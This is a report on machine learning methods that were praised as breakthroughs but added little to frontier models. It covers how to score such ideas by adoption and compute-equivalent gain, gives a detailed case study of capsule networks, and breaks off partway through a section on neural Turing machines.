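# Machine learning ideas hailed as breakthroughs that added little capability, and what they mean for restricting research

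## What a false positive is, and how to tell whether an idea delivered

In this report, a false positive is a method in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, that leading researchers, prize committees or the press hailed as a major advance but that did not make the strongest AI models more capable within a stated period. The field has produced many of them. They matter for policy because some proposals would restrict research on an idea before anyone knows what it can do (ex-ante restriction). For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which governments would stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

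Anyone applying such a rule has to sort ideas before their effect is known. Praise is one of the few signals available when a paper comes out, and it seems to be a weak one, since praised ideas often add little capability, as do ideas that nobody praised. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) examined why most proposed changes to the standard design of language models were never widely adopted, and found that many gave no improvement when compared in the same test setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed.

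How bad the dilemma is for research restrictions depends partly on how often hailed ideas deliver. Counting how often they do requires a scoring test chosen before looking at the cases. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the test to fit the cases one already knows.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a program made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number. These numbers, and a few similar ones, are the network's parameters. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce its errors.

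All this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, and researchers call the total "compute". *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its figures put the training of the leading models of 2025 at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

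The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in the input use information from other positions, so a model reading a pronoun can use the name twenty words earlier. A baseline is the standard method that researchers compare a new one against.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for parameters or compute, on the ground that the boundary moves as the technology advances.

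### What counts as hailed

An idea counts as hailed if there is dated evidence that people called it a major advance at or soon after publication, such as a conference award, a press article, or a recorded statement by a leading researcher. Citation counts don't qualify, because researchers cite a method for many reasons, including to report that they beat it.

Later recollections are not enough to show that an idea was hailed as a breakthrough either, though they can show where to look. Air Street Press, an investor's blog, recalls that capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, were quickly called "potentially revolutionary" and an "amazing breakthrough", but it gives neither the speakers nor the dates. Retrospectives like this are also selective. Writers looking for disappointments remember the praise that went to disappointing ideas, and they rarely write about methods that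 were moderately praised and turned out moderately useful.

A false negative is the opposite error, an idea that improved capabilities although few people recognised its importance at publication. Even the transformer had a mixed reception. Air Street Press reviewed the first discussion of the transformer paper on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and found that most commenters were interested or admiring. Some did not understand the paper, others expected it to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks.

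### What counts as delivering

An idea delivered if frontier models use it, or if it shows a compute-equivalent gain at large scale. Either is enough.

Adoption is the simpler of the two. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so a developer who builds a method into one has risked money on it. Barnett used adoption as his criterion when he catalogued 36 innovations in Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are prominent models whose developers had published extensive detail. He listed the methods the developers had implemented and left out those that were only widely cited.

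Compute-equivalent gain is a way of putting a number on an improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Their procedure looks for a pair of models, one with the technique and a larger one without it that cost more compute to train, and uses the difference in compute at comparable performance to express what the technique is worth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the general definition. Take an old method A and a new method B, and fix a measure of performance. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is the function f for which

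B, trained with compute C / f(C), performs as well as A, trained with compute C.

Suppose A reaches 70% on some test after 10^22 FLOP of training, and B reaches 70% after 2.5 × 10^21. Then C / f(C) is 2.5 × 10^21, so f(10^22) = 4, meaning B matches A with a quarter of the compute. Now suppose developers train both methods at a larger scale, and B needs 10^24 FLOP to match A at 10^24. Then f(10^24) = 1, and B no longer has an advantage. A value below 1 would mean that B needs more compute than A to reach the same score.

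So a claim such as "four times more efficient" is incomplete until it comes with an amount of compute. How much this can matter is clear from the comparison that Gundlach and colleagues ran between the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one step at a time. They trained small models of both kinds at a range of sizes and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each design the loss above an irreducible floor fell along a power law: a · C^(−α) for the LSTM, b · C^(−β) for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

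f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. In the experiments, the exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. That makes the exponent on C about 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one, and extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gave about 77.

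This kind of gain depends on scale, which makes ideas hard to score. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish advances that help at any level of compute from those whose benefit appears only at high compute. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the baseline at small scale and better at large scale. The result of a small experiment, good or bad, therefore does not prove whether an idea will help at large scale.

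This is why the test requires a gain at large scale. Large scale has no natural starting point, so it is probably sensible to report the test's compute next to that of frontier models at the time, and to trust the result less the wider the gap. Extrapolating across the gap is risky. From their small models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes to language-model training between 2012 and 2023 produced a total gain of about 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter in either direction, the same calculation gives anything from 485 to 35,860, even when they hold the curve fixed at a point inside their measured range.

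The choice of baseline can mislead as badly as the choice of scale, because a wasteful baseline makes later methods look better. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that matching AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later. They add that the figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's makers had stopped after 62 passes through their training images, even though the later methods would have been the same.

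An old baseline can also exaggerate progress. Gundlach and colleagues measure the gain from a series of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Each model in the series uses more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at about 2x, showing no progress, when the baseline is an ordinary transformer. The right baseline for a hailed idea is the best standard method at the date of the verdict, tuned as much as the new method was.

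The measure of performance also needs stating. Much of the literature compares methods by perplexity, a transformation of the loss. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) cites several studies in which perplexity did not reliably predict accuracy on practical tasks. A method can therefore get better at predicting text without getting better at, say, answering questions. Sometimes f has no value, because A levels off below the performance that B reaches and no amount of compute lets A catch up.

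The formula also misses some improvements. In Barnett's published table, 13 of the 36 innovations perform a calculation mathematically equivalent to the one they replaced. They produce the same model but save memory or time, or spread the work better over many chips. They score about 1 in terms of FLOP, yet developers of very large models depend on them, so checking for adoption identifies them as useful. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which computes attention faster on existing chips.

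Compute-equivalent gain identifies ideas that work but that no developer has adopted yet. It can also be extended to methods that improve a model after its main training run, which is useful because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from such methods and from extra compute at the time of use. But the extended measure can miss the cost of running a model. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite puts the move to "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, at a tenfold gain in training compute, without counting how much more they cost to run.

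An idea can deliver and still add only a little. SwiGLU, a variant of one small function inside the transformer, passes the test by adoption because Llama 3 uses it. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. Barnett assumes that all such improvements together reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 each year. A regulator would hardly care about a single factor of 1.17, so a verdict should include the size of the gain wherever somebody has measured it.

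### Hard cases

An idea that is useful only on phones, or in one application, is a false positive here if people hailed it as a major advance in AI. The term concerns the capability of frontier models, not whether the work was worth doing. For example, a method might let a phone transcribe speech with a tenth of the energy but do nothing for any frontier model, and its inventors could still rightly call it a success.

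*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses a broader definition of frontier AI that includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain. By that definition, an idea that produced the best protein-structure model would have delivered. The narrower reading, which counts only general capability, fits the question of restriction better. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, leaves research on specific applications free so long as it does not advance general capability. But under the narrower reading, a method should not be judged permanently by its first application. The transformer's inventors, for example, tested it mainly on translation.

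**An idea whose descendant succeeded.** It is easy to give an earlier idea too much credit, because almost any successful method resembles some earlier one if the description is loose enough. Air Street Press remarks that capsule networks are conceptually somewhat related to mixture-of-experts models and to the transformer's attention, since all of them select which parts of a network or an input to use. Even if they are, the resemblance doesn't show that either descended from capsule networks. The transformer paper was already public in the summer of 2017, when capsule networks were only becoming famous.

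Under a stricter rule, an earlier idea gets credit only if the developers of the model, or of the method they used, name it as the source of the specific mechanism. A shared ambition or metaphor is not enough. Barnett includes an earlier innovation that "inspired" a change in one of his models if the developers cite it. His table has separate entries for multi-token prediction, a training method from April 2024 in which the model predicts several pieces of text ahead, and for the version DeepSeek built into DeepSeek-V3 that December.

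The rule will miss some real influence, because researchers absorb ideas without citing them and can learn from a failed method what to avoid. But this influence is almost impossible to measure, and no idea would fail a test that allowed for it.

In February 2014, three researchers published a paper on warp specialization, a way of programming graphics chips in which different groups of threads do different jobs. Barnett's catalogue includes the idea because DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3 more than ten years later. Anyone who scored it in 2019 by its use in language models would have found none, which was correct on the evidence available then.

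Warp specialization is closer to a false negative than a false positive, because it was not hailed as a breakthrough in AI. But a hailed idea can face the same delay. Sparse attention, which lets each position in the input draw on only some of the others, also reached leading models years after it was first published. A method may have to wait for suitable chips, longer inputs, or models large enough to show its benefit.

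Every verdict therefore needs a date. "By October 2026, nine years after publication, no documented frontier model used capsule networks" can be checked, and a single counterexample could overturn it, whereas "capsule networks failed" is too vague to check. The verdict also depends on how much time has passed since publication. An idea can be a false positive after five years and a success after eleven, so the same set of ideas will have a lower success rate over five years than over eleven. A comparison between two old ideas and two recent ones has to allow each the same number of years.

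**Some ideas may be in use where nobody outside can see them.** This is the hardest case, and it affects all the others. Several leading companies no longer publish their models' designs. Barnett says that his catalogue misses whatever Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic developed and used in private, and that these laboratories often work at the largest scales. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an earlier count, had the same limit. It took the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023 and recorded an innovation as adopted if the developers' own paper gave evidence of it.

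Adoption is therefore visible mainly in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Running such a model requires its architecture, so anyone who can run it can also see whether it has a capsule layer or an external memory. Training leaves much less evidence, and outsiders learn how the developers filtered their data or which training methods they tried only if the developers report it. Automated design is especially hard to detect, because a network found by a search algorithm can look exactly like one an engineer designed by hand.

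Developers' reports are also slanted. Barnett notes that developers tend to cite work from their own organisation, and that DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3.

Open models provide some evidence about closed ones. If developers built strong open models without a given idea, the idea was not necessary for models of that strength. But closed laboratories often have more compute, so they would be the first to see a gain that depends on scale. If an idea helps only at the very largest scale, one company could be using it daily while everyone else believes it doesn't work.

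The evidence that an idea delivered is stronger than the evidence that one did not. A method in the published code of an open frontier model has clearly delivered. The verdict "did not deliver" nearly always rests on an absence of evidence. No documented model uses the method, and nobody has reported a gain from it at large scale, usually because nobody thought a large test was worth the money. It is more careful to write "no observed adoption" and to give the date and the kind of models that people could inspect. For the same reason, a count of false positives is better read as an upper limit on the true number.

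### The four cases

Four hailed ideas are old enough, and well enough documented, to put through this test.

- Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google Brain proposed in 2017, group a network's units into small clusters that record the position and size of a feature as well as its presence, so that the network can recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle.
- Neural Turing machines, which came from the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, give a neural network a separate memory that it learns to read from and write to, much as a computer program does.
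- Neural architecture search hands the design of a network to an algorithm, which tries out many candidate designs and keeps the ones that perform best.
- Efficient attention is a family of methods that replace the transformer's attention, whose cost grows with the square of the length of the input, with something cheaper.

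## Capsule networks and the test of larger images

In 2017 most image-recognition systems were convolutional networks. These networks slide small pattern detectors across an image, so a detector that learns to find an edge in one corner can find it anywhere. Many also apply max-pooling between layers, which divides the grid of detector outputs into small blocks and keeps only the strongest output in each. Pooling helps the network tolerate small shifts, but it discards the exact position of whatever the detector found.

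Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Google and the University of Toronto, thought this loss was serious because recognizing an object depends on how its parts are arranged. A cat's nose and mouth, for example, have to be in the right places relative to each other. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) added that convolution can handle an object moving sideways, but handling rotation, stretching and changes of size too requires either copying the detectors across a grid that grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change, or enlarging the training set at a similar rate. They proposed a network that records the position and angle of each part and checks whether the parts fit together.

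### How routing by agreement works

A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a certain thing, such as a pen stroke, is in the image. Its direction encodes properties of the stroke such as position, size and slant. If the stroke tilts, the arrow should turn but stay the same length.

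Suppose a lower layer has capsules numbered i and the layer above has capsules numbered j. Each lower capsule first predicts what each upper capsule should output, by multiplying its own output u_i by a matrix of learned weights:

û_(j|i) = W_ij · u_i

The matrix stores the geometric relation between a part and a whole. Someone who knows a nose's position and tilt can work out where the face must be, and the relation between the two stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

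Each lower capsule then divides its output among the capsules above. The shares are the coupling coefficients c_ij, and they sum to 1 for each lower capsule:

c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik)

The scores b_ij start at zero, so at first every upper capsule gets an equal share. Each upper capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares:

s_j = Σ_i c_ij · û_(j|i)

A squashing function shrinks the result so that its length can serve as a probability:

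v_j = [ |s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²) ] · [ s_j / |s_j| ]

The second bracket keeps the arrow's direction, and the first sets its length. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 10 becomes about 0.99.

Finally, the network compares each prediction with the output that the upper capsule actually produced, and adds the agreement to the score:

b_ij ← b_ij + û_(j|i) · v_j

The dot is the scalar product, which is large when two long arrows point the same way. A lower capsule therefore sends more of its output to the upper capsules that its prediction matched. The network repeats this cycle a few times for each image, and Sabour and colleagues recommend three. Training adjusts the matrices W_ij, but the network resets the shares for each image.

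Suppose one lower capsule has found a horizontal stroke and another a slanted stroke, and the upper layer has one capsule for the digit 7 and one for the digit 4. For the 7, both lower capsules predict the vector (2, 0), so their predictions agree. For the 4, the horizontal-stroke capsule predicts (0, 2) and the slanted-stroke capsule predicts (2, 0), so their predictions differ on how the 4 would be oriented.

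In the first round all shares are 0.5. The total for the 7 is (2, 0), whose squared length is 4, so squashing gives a length of 4/5, or 0.80. The total for the 4 is (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, which gives 2/3, or 0.67. Each stroke's agreement with the 7 is 2 × 0.80 = 1.60. The output for the 4 is (0.47, 0.47), so each stroke's agreement with it is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94. The new share for the 7 is exp(1.60) / [exp(1.60) + exp(0.94)], or 0.66. Two more rounds go as follows:

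| Round | Share each stroke sends to the 7 | Share each stroke sends to the 4 | Length of the 7's output | Length of the 4's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The two digits start out nearly level, and after three rounds the 7 is clearly ahead. With several layers of capsules, the strong links should form what Sabour and colleagues call a parse tree, a different one for each image. In this hierarchy, strokes belong to shapes and shapes belong to objects. Most of the advantages people expected from capsules depend on this tree.

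### Results on small images

The first network was shallow. An ordinary convolutional layer fed 1,152 "primary" capsules, which fed ten capsules, one for each digit. Routing occurred only between the two capsule layers. A second, small network was trained to redraw the digit from the correct capsule's output, which pushed that capsule to encode how the digit looked.

On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of the test images. A convolutional baseline with about four times as many parameters misclassified 0.39%. When Sabour and colleagues overlaid pairs of digits, the error was 5.2% for capsules and 8.1% for a convolutional network. They also trained both kinds of network on upright digits and tested them on affNIST, a set of slightly rotated and stretched digits. The capsule network classified 79% correctly and the convolutional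 network 66%.

"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" also tested routing itself. All shares start equal, so a network that stops after one round does not really route anything. On single digits, using three rounds instead of one cut the error only from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four images in the test set of 10,000. Without the redrawing task, there was no improvement (0.34% with one round, 0.35% with three). Routing helped much more on overlapping digits, where it cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

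The result was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Sabour and colleagues combined seven capsule networks and still had an error of 10.6%, which they said was about what convolutional networks had achieved when first tried on the set. They partly blamed the backgrounds. A capsule network is meant to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds of real photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

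Within months, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) published a second version in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*. It replaced the arrow with a 4 × 4 matrix for the pose and a separate number for the probability that the object is there. Its routing looks for tight clusters of predictions using expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters. They tested it mainly on smallNORB, a set of grey stereo photographs of toys from many angles. The first version had an error of 2.7% on this set, and the previous best was 2.56%. The second version reached 1.8%, or 1.4% when it averaged over several crops of each image. It used 310,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million for their convolutional baseline.

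More rounds of routing seemed to help here, since the error was 9.7% with one round and 1.8% with three. A fair comparison also supported the viewpoint claim. Hinton and colleagues stopped training the capsule network when it matched the baseline on familiar camera directions, then tested both on new ones. The baseline misclassified 20% of the images and the capsule network 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, the capsule network's error was 11.9%, so the new routing had not solved the problem with photographs.

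Other programmers had trouble reproducing the smallNORB result. A table in the code repository *matrix capsules with em routing* lists 97.8% accuracy for the original and between 74.8% and 95.4% for independent versions.

### The reception in 2017

Hinton told Wired that the idea had long made intuitive sense to him and that he finally had a version that worked well, a remark repeated in Futurism's *We've Finally Created an AI Network That's Been Decades in the Making*. In late November he told the New York Times that he thought "history is going to repeat itself", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). He meant that capsules could matter as much as his earlier work on neural networks. By December, *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (Xi, Bing and Jin, 2017) was calling capsules "a recent breakthrough".

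This is enough to count the idea as hailed, although the praise came with reservations. In the Wired article *Google's Artificial-Intelligence Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks* (2017), the psychologist Gary Marcus welcomed the change of direction but said it was too early to tell how far the design would go. According to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*, Hinton told a Toronto conference in November 2017 that capsules worked impressively on small datasets, but added, "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it". Following his advice would have meant waiting for results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers commonly sort into 1,000 classes.

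Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues reported in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that more than five years after the original capsule network was introduced, nobody had shown it working on ImageNet. The best capsule variant they found in the literature classified 60.07% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the best transformer-based and convolutional systems they cite both exceeded 90%.

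### What happens inside a trained capsule network

Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for the parse tree in trained networks. They built 121 capsule architectures with one to eight routing layers and tested 81 on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. If the tree exists, a capsule should send its output to different parents for different images, because the same stroke can belong to a 7 in one image and a 4 in another. The capsule should also stay equally active when the object rotates.

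To test for the first property, they measured how much each share varied from image to image. They compared this with the variation under ideal routing, in which a capsule always picks a single parent and picks all parents equally often. From the comparison they calculated how many parents a capsule effectively chose among. In networks with four routing layers, the number was 4.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.8, from the bottom layer to the top. So in the middle layers, a capsule's route was almost fixed as soon as it became active. The shares varied even less on CIFAR-10.

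The second property failed too. Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted the images. The stronger the change, the more weakly a capsule's activity afterwards correlated with its activity before. They also show two similar images for which the same network built visibly different trees.

Many capsules were also dead, which Mitterreiter and colleagues define as having an output that stays close to zero for all images. In their main affNIST experiment, 7% of the capsules in the second layer were dead, 56% in the third and 63% in the fourth. In one layer of the best model with five routing layers, 29 of 32 capsules were dead. When fewer capsules remain alive than there are classes, the tree cannot carry separate information about each class.

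They trace the deaths to the way the network learns. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error would change with that weight. For a capsule below the top layer, the two relevant gradients are

gradient of W_ij = (gradient of û_(j|i)) · u_i

gradient of u_i = Σ_j (gradient of û_(j|i)) · W_ij

The first is small when the capsule's output u_i is small, and the second is small when its weights are small. Once the output and weights are both close to zero, neither can grow again. The top layer avoids this because the training objective acts on it directly and forces the capsule for the correct class to be active. The objective does not act directly on capsules in the middle layers, and in the experiments a dead capsule never became active again.

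This explains why the 2017 results could be genuine but misleading. The first network had only one routing layer, and no capsule died in the best one-layer model that Mitterreiter and colleagues tested. But a hierarchy of parts needs several layers, and accuracy fell with more than two. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78% with one routing layer, 79% with two, 77% with three, 69% with four, 49% with five and 43% with six.

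Mitterreiter and colleagues also replaced routing with fixed, equal shares. On affNIST, this improved all 21 models for which they list both results, typically by three to six percentage points. The best of these models scored 92% with equal shares and 88% with routing. So routing was probably not the source of the robustness to rotation and stretching that Sabour and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, however, routing did better in 19 of the 21 listed models and tied in the other two, and some of the deeper networks failed almost completely without it. Mitterreiter and colleagues write as if equal shares were better in general, but their tables support this only for the digit images.

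Their main tests covered only the original routing method, so a better one might have kept the capsules alive. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested three others in *Vanishing Activations*: the expectation-maximisation routing of 2018, a Bayesian version, and "self-routing", in which each capsule computes its own shares without looking for agreement. They trained each with one to ten extra capsule layers on five image sets. As the networks got deeper, more capsules died and accuracy fell. A ten-layer network with expectation-maximisation routing, trained on photographs of ten dog breeds, ended with every capsule dead and 11.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Self-routing held up best, but extra layers did not improve it either.

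### Bad design or unsuitable hardware

Barham and Isard (2019) described a different obstacle in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. They argued that software and chips had become so specialised for established methods that unusual ones could hardly compete. The wider argument, known as the "hardware lottery", is that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware, and a good idea that doesn't suit it can look like a failure.

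Barham and Isard used capsules as their main example because they had met the problem while researching them. Nearly all machine learning research runs on accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Programming these chips well is difficult, so engineers tune a small set of common operations by hand. A convolutional capsule layer fits none of these operations, and Barham and Isard found that it ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor but badly on accelerators. Tools that generate code for new operations did not reliably help. In one trial on an ordinary convolution, the generated code was still eight times slower after an hour of searching. A tool called Tensor Comprehensions found code that beat a hand-tuned version after about 17 minutes, but only for a single operation in what might be a large program. The fastest practical solution was to build capsules from existing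 operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

The slowdown was real, but part of it came from the algorithm. Mitterreiter and colleagues compared routing with the transformer's attention for a layer with n input and n output vectors of d numbers each. The number of calculations grows as

n² · d² for routing, and n² · d + n · d² for attention.

With n = 1,000 and d = 64, the counts are about 4.1 billion for routing and 68 million for attention, a factor of 60 that doesn't depend on the hardware. The stored weights differ even more, because attention applies the same matrices to every vector while routing needs a separate matrix for each pair of capsules. For MNIST, the original routing layer has 1,152 × 10 such pairs and about 1.5 million parameters. The same design applied to ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels would have about 346,000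 primary capsules and 1,000 classes, and Mitterreiter and colleagues put its routing layer at 44 billion parameters. An engineer can avoid this by shrinking the image more before it reaches the capsules, as Mitterreiter and colleagues did in their own experiments. As early as 2018, *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* said that the computational demands of routing had kept capsules from being used on ImageNet.

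Hardware also can't explain the dead capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues found them in networks that had finished training on small images, and faster chips would only have produced the same networks sooner. But slow hardware could explain why nobody fixed the problem. Sabour and colleagues had warned in 2017 that capsules would need many more small insights before they could beat a mature technology, and slow code makes each of those insights take longer to find. Everett and colleagues point out that just stacking layers didn't work for convolutional networks at first either, until researchers found techniques that kept information flowing through deep networks.

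But capsules received plenty of attention. Mitterreiter and colleagues describe a great deal of follow-up work and cite at least eight alternative routing methods. Some of this work borrowed the techniques that had made deep convolutional networks work. One variant, DeepCaps, added connections that skip over layers. In *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, Sahu and Altahhan (2024) judge its improvement on CIFAR-10 not significant. They instead removed the least informative channels from the early layers, and report that this left fewer capsules inactive and improved accuracy. But they too worked only with CIFAR-10, on networks with at most ten intermediate capsule layers.

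On balance, the design explains the failure better than the hardware does, though the hardware probably slowed attempts to fix the design. This applies only to the versions that people built. Whether a vision system should represent objects as hierarchies of parts remains an open question, and Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude only that the 2017 network does not implement that idea adequately. In 2021 Hinton proposed a different design, GLOM, which aims for the same kind of hierarchy without routing. Nobody had implemented it when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote their paper.

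Work on capsules continues, mostly on small or specialised problems. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) offered a proof that the routing procedure converges, *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025) dealt with medical images, and *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) combined different kinds of data about borrowers. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsules because they "work especially well on small datasets". No attempt at ImageNet scale seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and no frontier model has been observed to use capsules, so capsule networks count as a false positive nine years after publication.

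### Checking the mechanism and the scale

Two questions would have exposed the weakness of capsules, and both apply to other hailed ideas. The first is whether the trained network contains the mechanism that is supposed to explain its results. For capsules, this means measuring whether the routes change from image to image, counting the units that remain active, and replacing routing with equal shares to see what is lost. These tests need to be run on the kind of network the claim is about. In the shallow networks of 2017 and 2018, routing did better than equal shares on images of overlapping digits and of toys, and only deeper networks showed that the hierarchy did not form.

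Methods can work for reasons their inventors did not suspect, so a missing mechanism doesn't prove that a method is useless. But it removes the main reason to expect that a gain on small problems will carry over to large ones, so the other question is whether the gain holds on larger and more varied data. The CIFAR-10 result was a warning from the start, but it was easy to excuse in a first attempt.

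Mitterreiter and colleagues cite work from 2019, two years after the first paper, that found neither extra depth nor routing improved the accuracy of several capsule designs. They did not publish their own explanation of the dead capsules until 2023. A regulator deciding in November 2017 would have had the praise, the results on digits and toys, one disappointing figure for photographs, and Hinton's advice to wait for large datasets.

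## Neural Turing machines and the test of reliable training

When programmers rebuilt the neural Turing machine, a design from 2014, their training runs sometimes failed outright. This was a more basic problem than the one with capsule networks, where rebuilt versions often had lower accuracy than Hinton's team had reported.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a neural network with a separate memory that the network was trained to use. The name refers to Alan Turing's theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The design borrows from ordinary computers, which keep the processor separate from the memory, so memory can be added without changing the processor. Neural networks had no such separation. An LSTM stores what it has read in a fixed number of internal units, and its parameter count grows with the square of that number.

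### One step of the machine

The memory is a table with N rows, called locations, each holding M numbers. A neural network called the controller receives the input and controls one or more read heads and write heads.

An ordinary computer reads one memory location at a time. That would make training impossible here, because training relies on knowing how a slight change in each parameter changes the error, and jumping from one location to another changes the result abruptly. Each head therefore reads or writes to some degree at every location, using weights w(i) that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Most of the weight should fall on a single location.

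The machine computes the weights in four stages. It begins by looking for content. The controller produces a key k, and the machine compares the key with every location:

w_c(i) = exp(β · K[k, M(i)]) / Σ_j exp(β · K[k, M(j)])

K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A larger β concentrates the weight on the best match.

Next comes interpolation. A number g between 0 and 1 sets how much of this result to use and how much of the head's weights from the previous step to keep:

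w_g = g · w_c + (1 − g) · w_previous

The machine can then shift the weights to neighbouring locations, so that it can go through a list in order. The controller gives a share s to each permitted shift, and the last location counts as a neighbour of the first:

w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j) · s(i − j)

Shifting tends to blur the weights, so the last stage sharpens them by raising each to a power γ of at least 1:

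w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ

A read head returns the weighted average of all locations, r = Σ_i w(i) · M(i). A write head first erases and then adds, using an erase vector e and an add vector a:

M(i) ← M(i) · [1 − w(i) · e] + w(i) · a

Suppose the memory has three locations containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the head was on location 3 at the previous step. The controller wants the item that follows (1, 0), so it searches for (1, 0) and shifts forward by one. The weights, rounded, develop as follows:

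| Stage | Setting | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | key (1, 0), β = 3 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interpolation | g = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Shift | 0.9 forward by one, 0.1 no shift | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Sharpening | γ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The head reads (0.07, 0.92), which is close to the (0, 1) stored in location 2. If a write head with the same weights is then used to replace that item with (0.5, 0.5), with erase vector e = (1, 1), location 2 becomes (0.46, 0.54), which is close to the target. But location 1, which should have stayed the same, also changes from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.04). One such unintended change is harmless, but over hundreds of steps they can add up unless the controller learns to keep its weights very sharp.

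### Copying, recalling and sorting

Graves and colleagues tested the machine on five small artificial tasks and compared it with an LSTM that had no external memory. In the copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, the machine copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back by a place. The LSTM's copying failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20.

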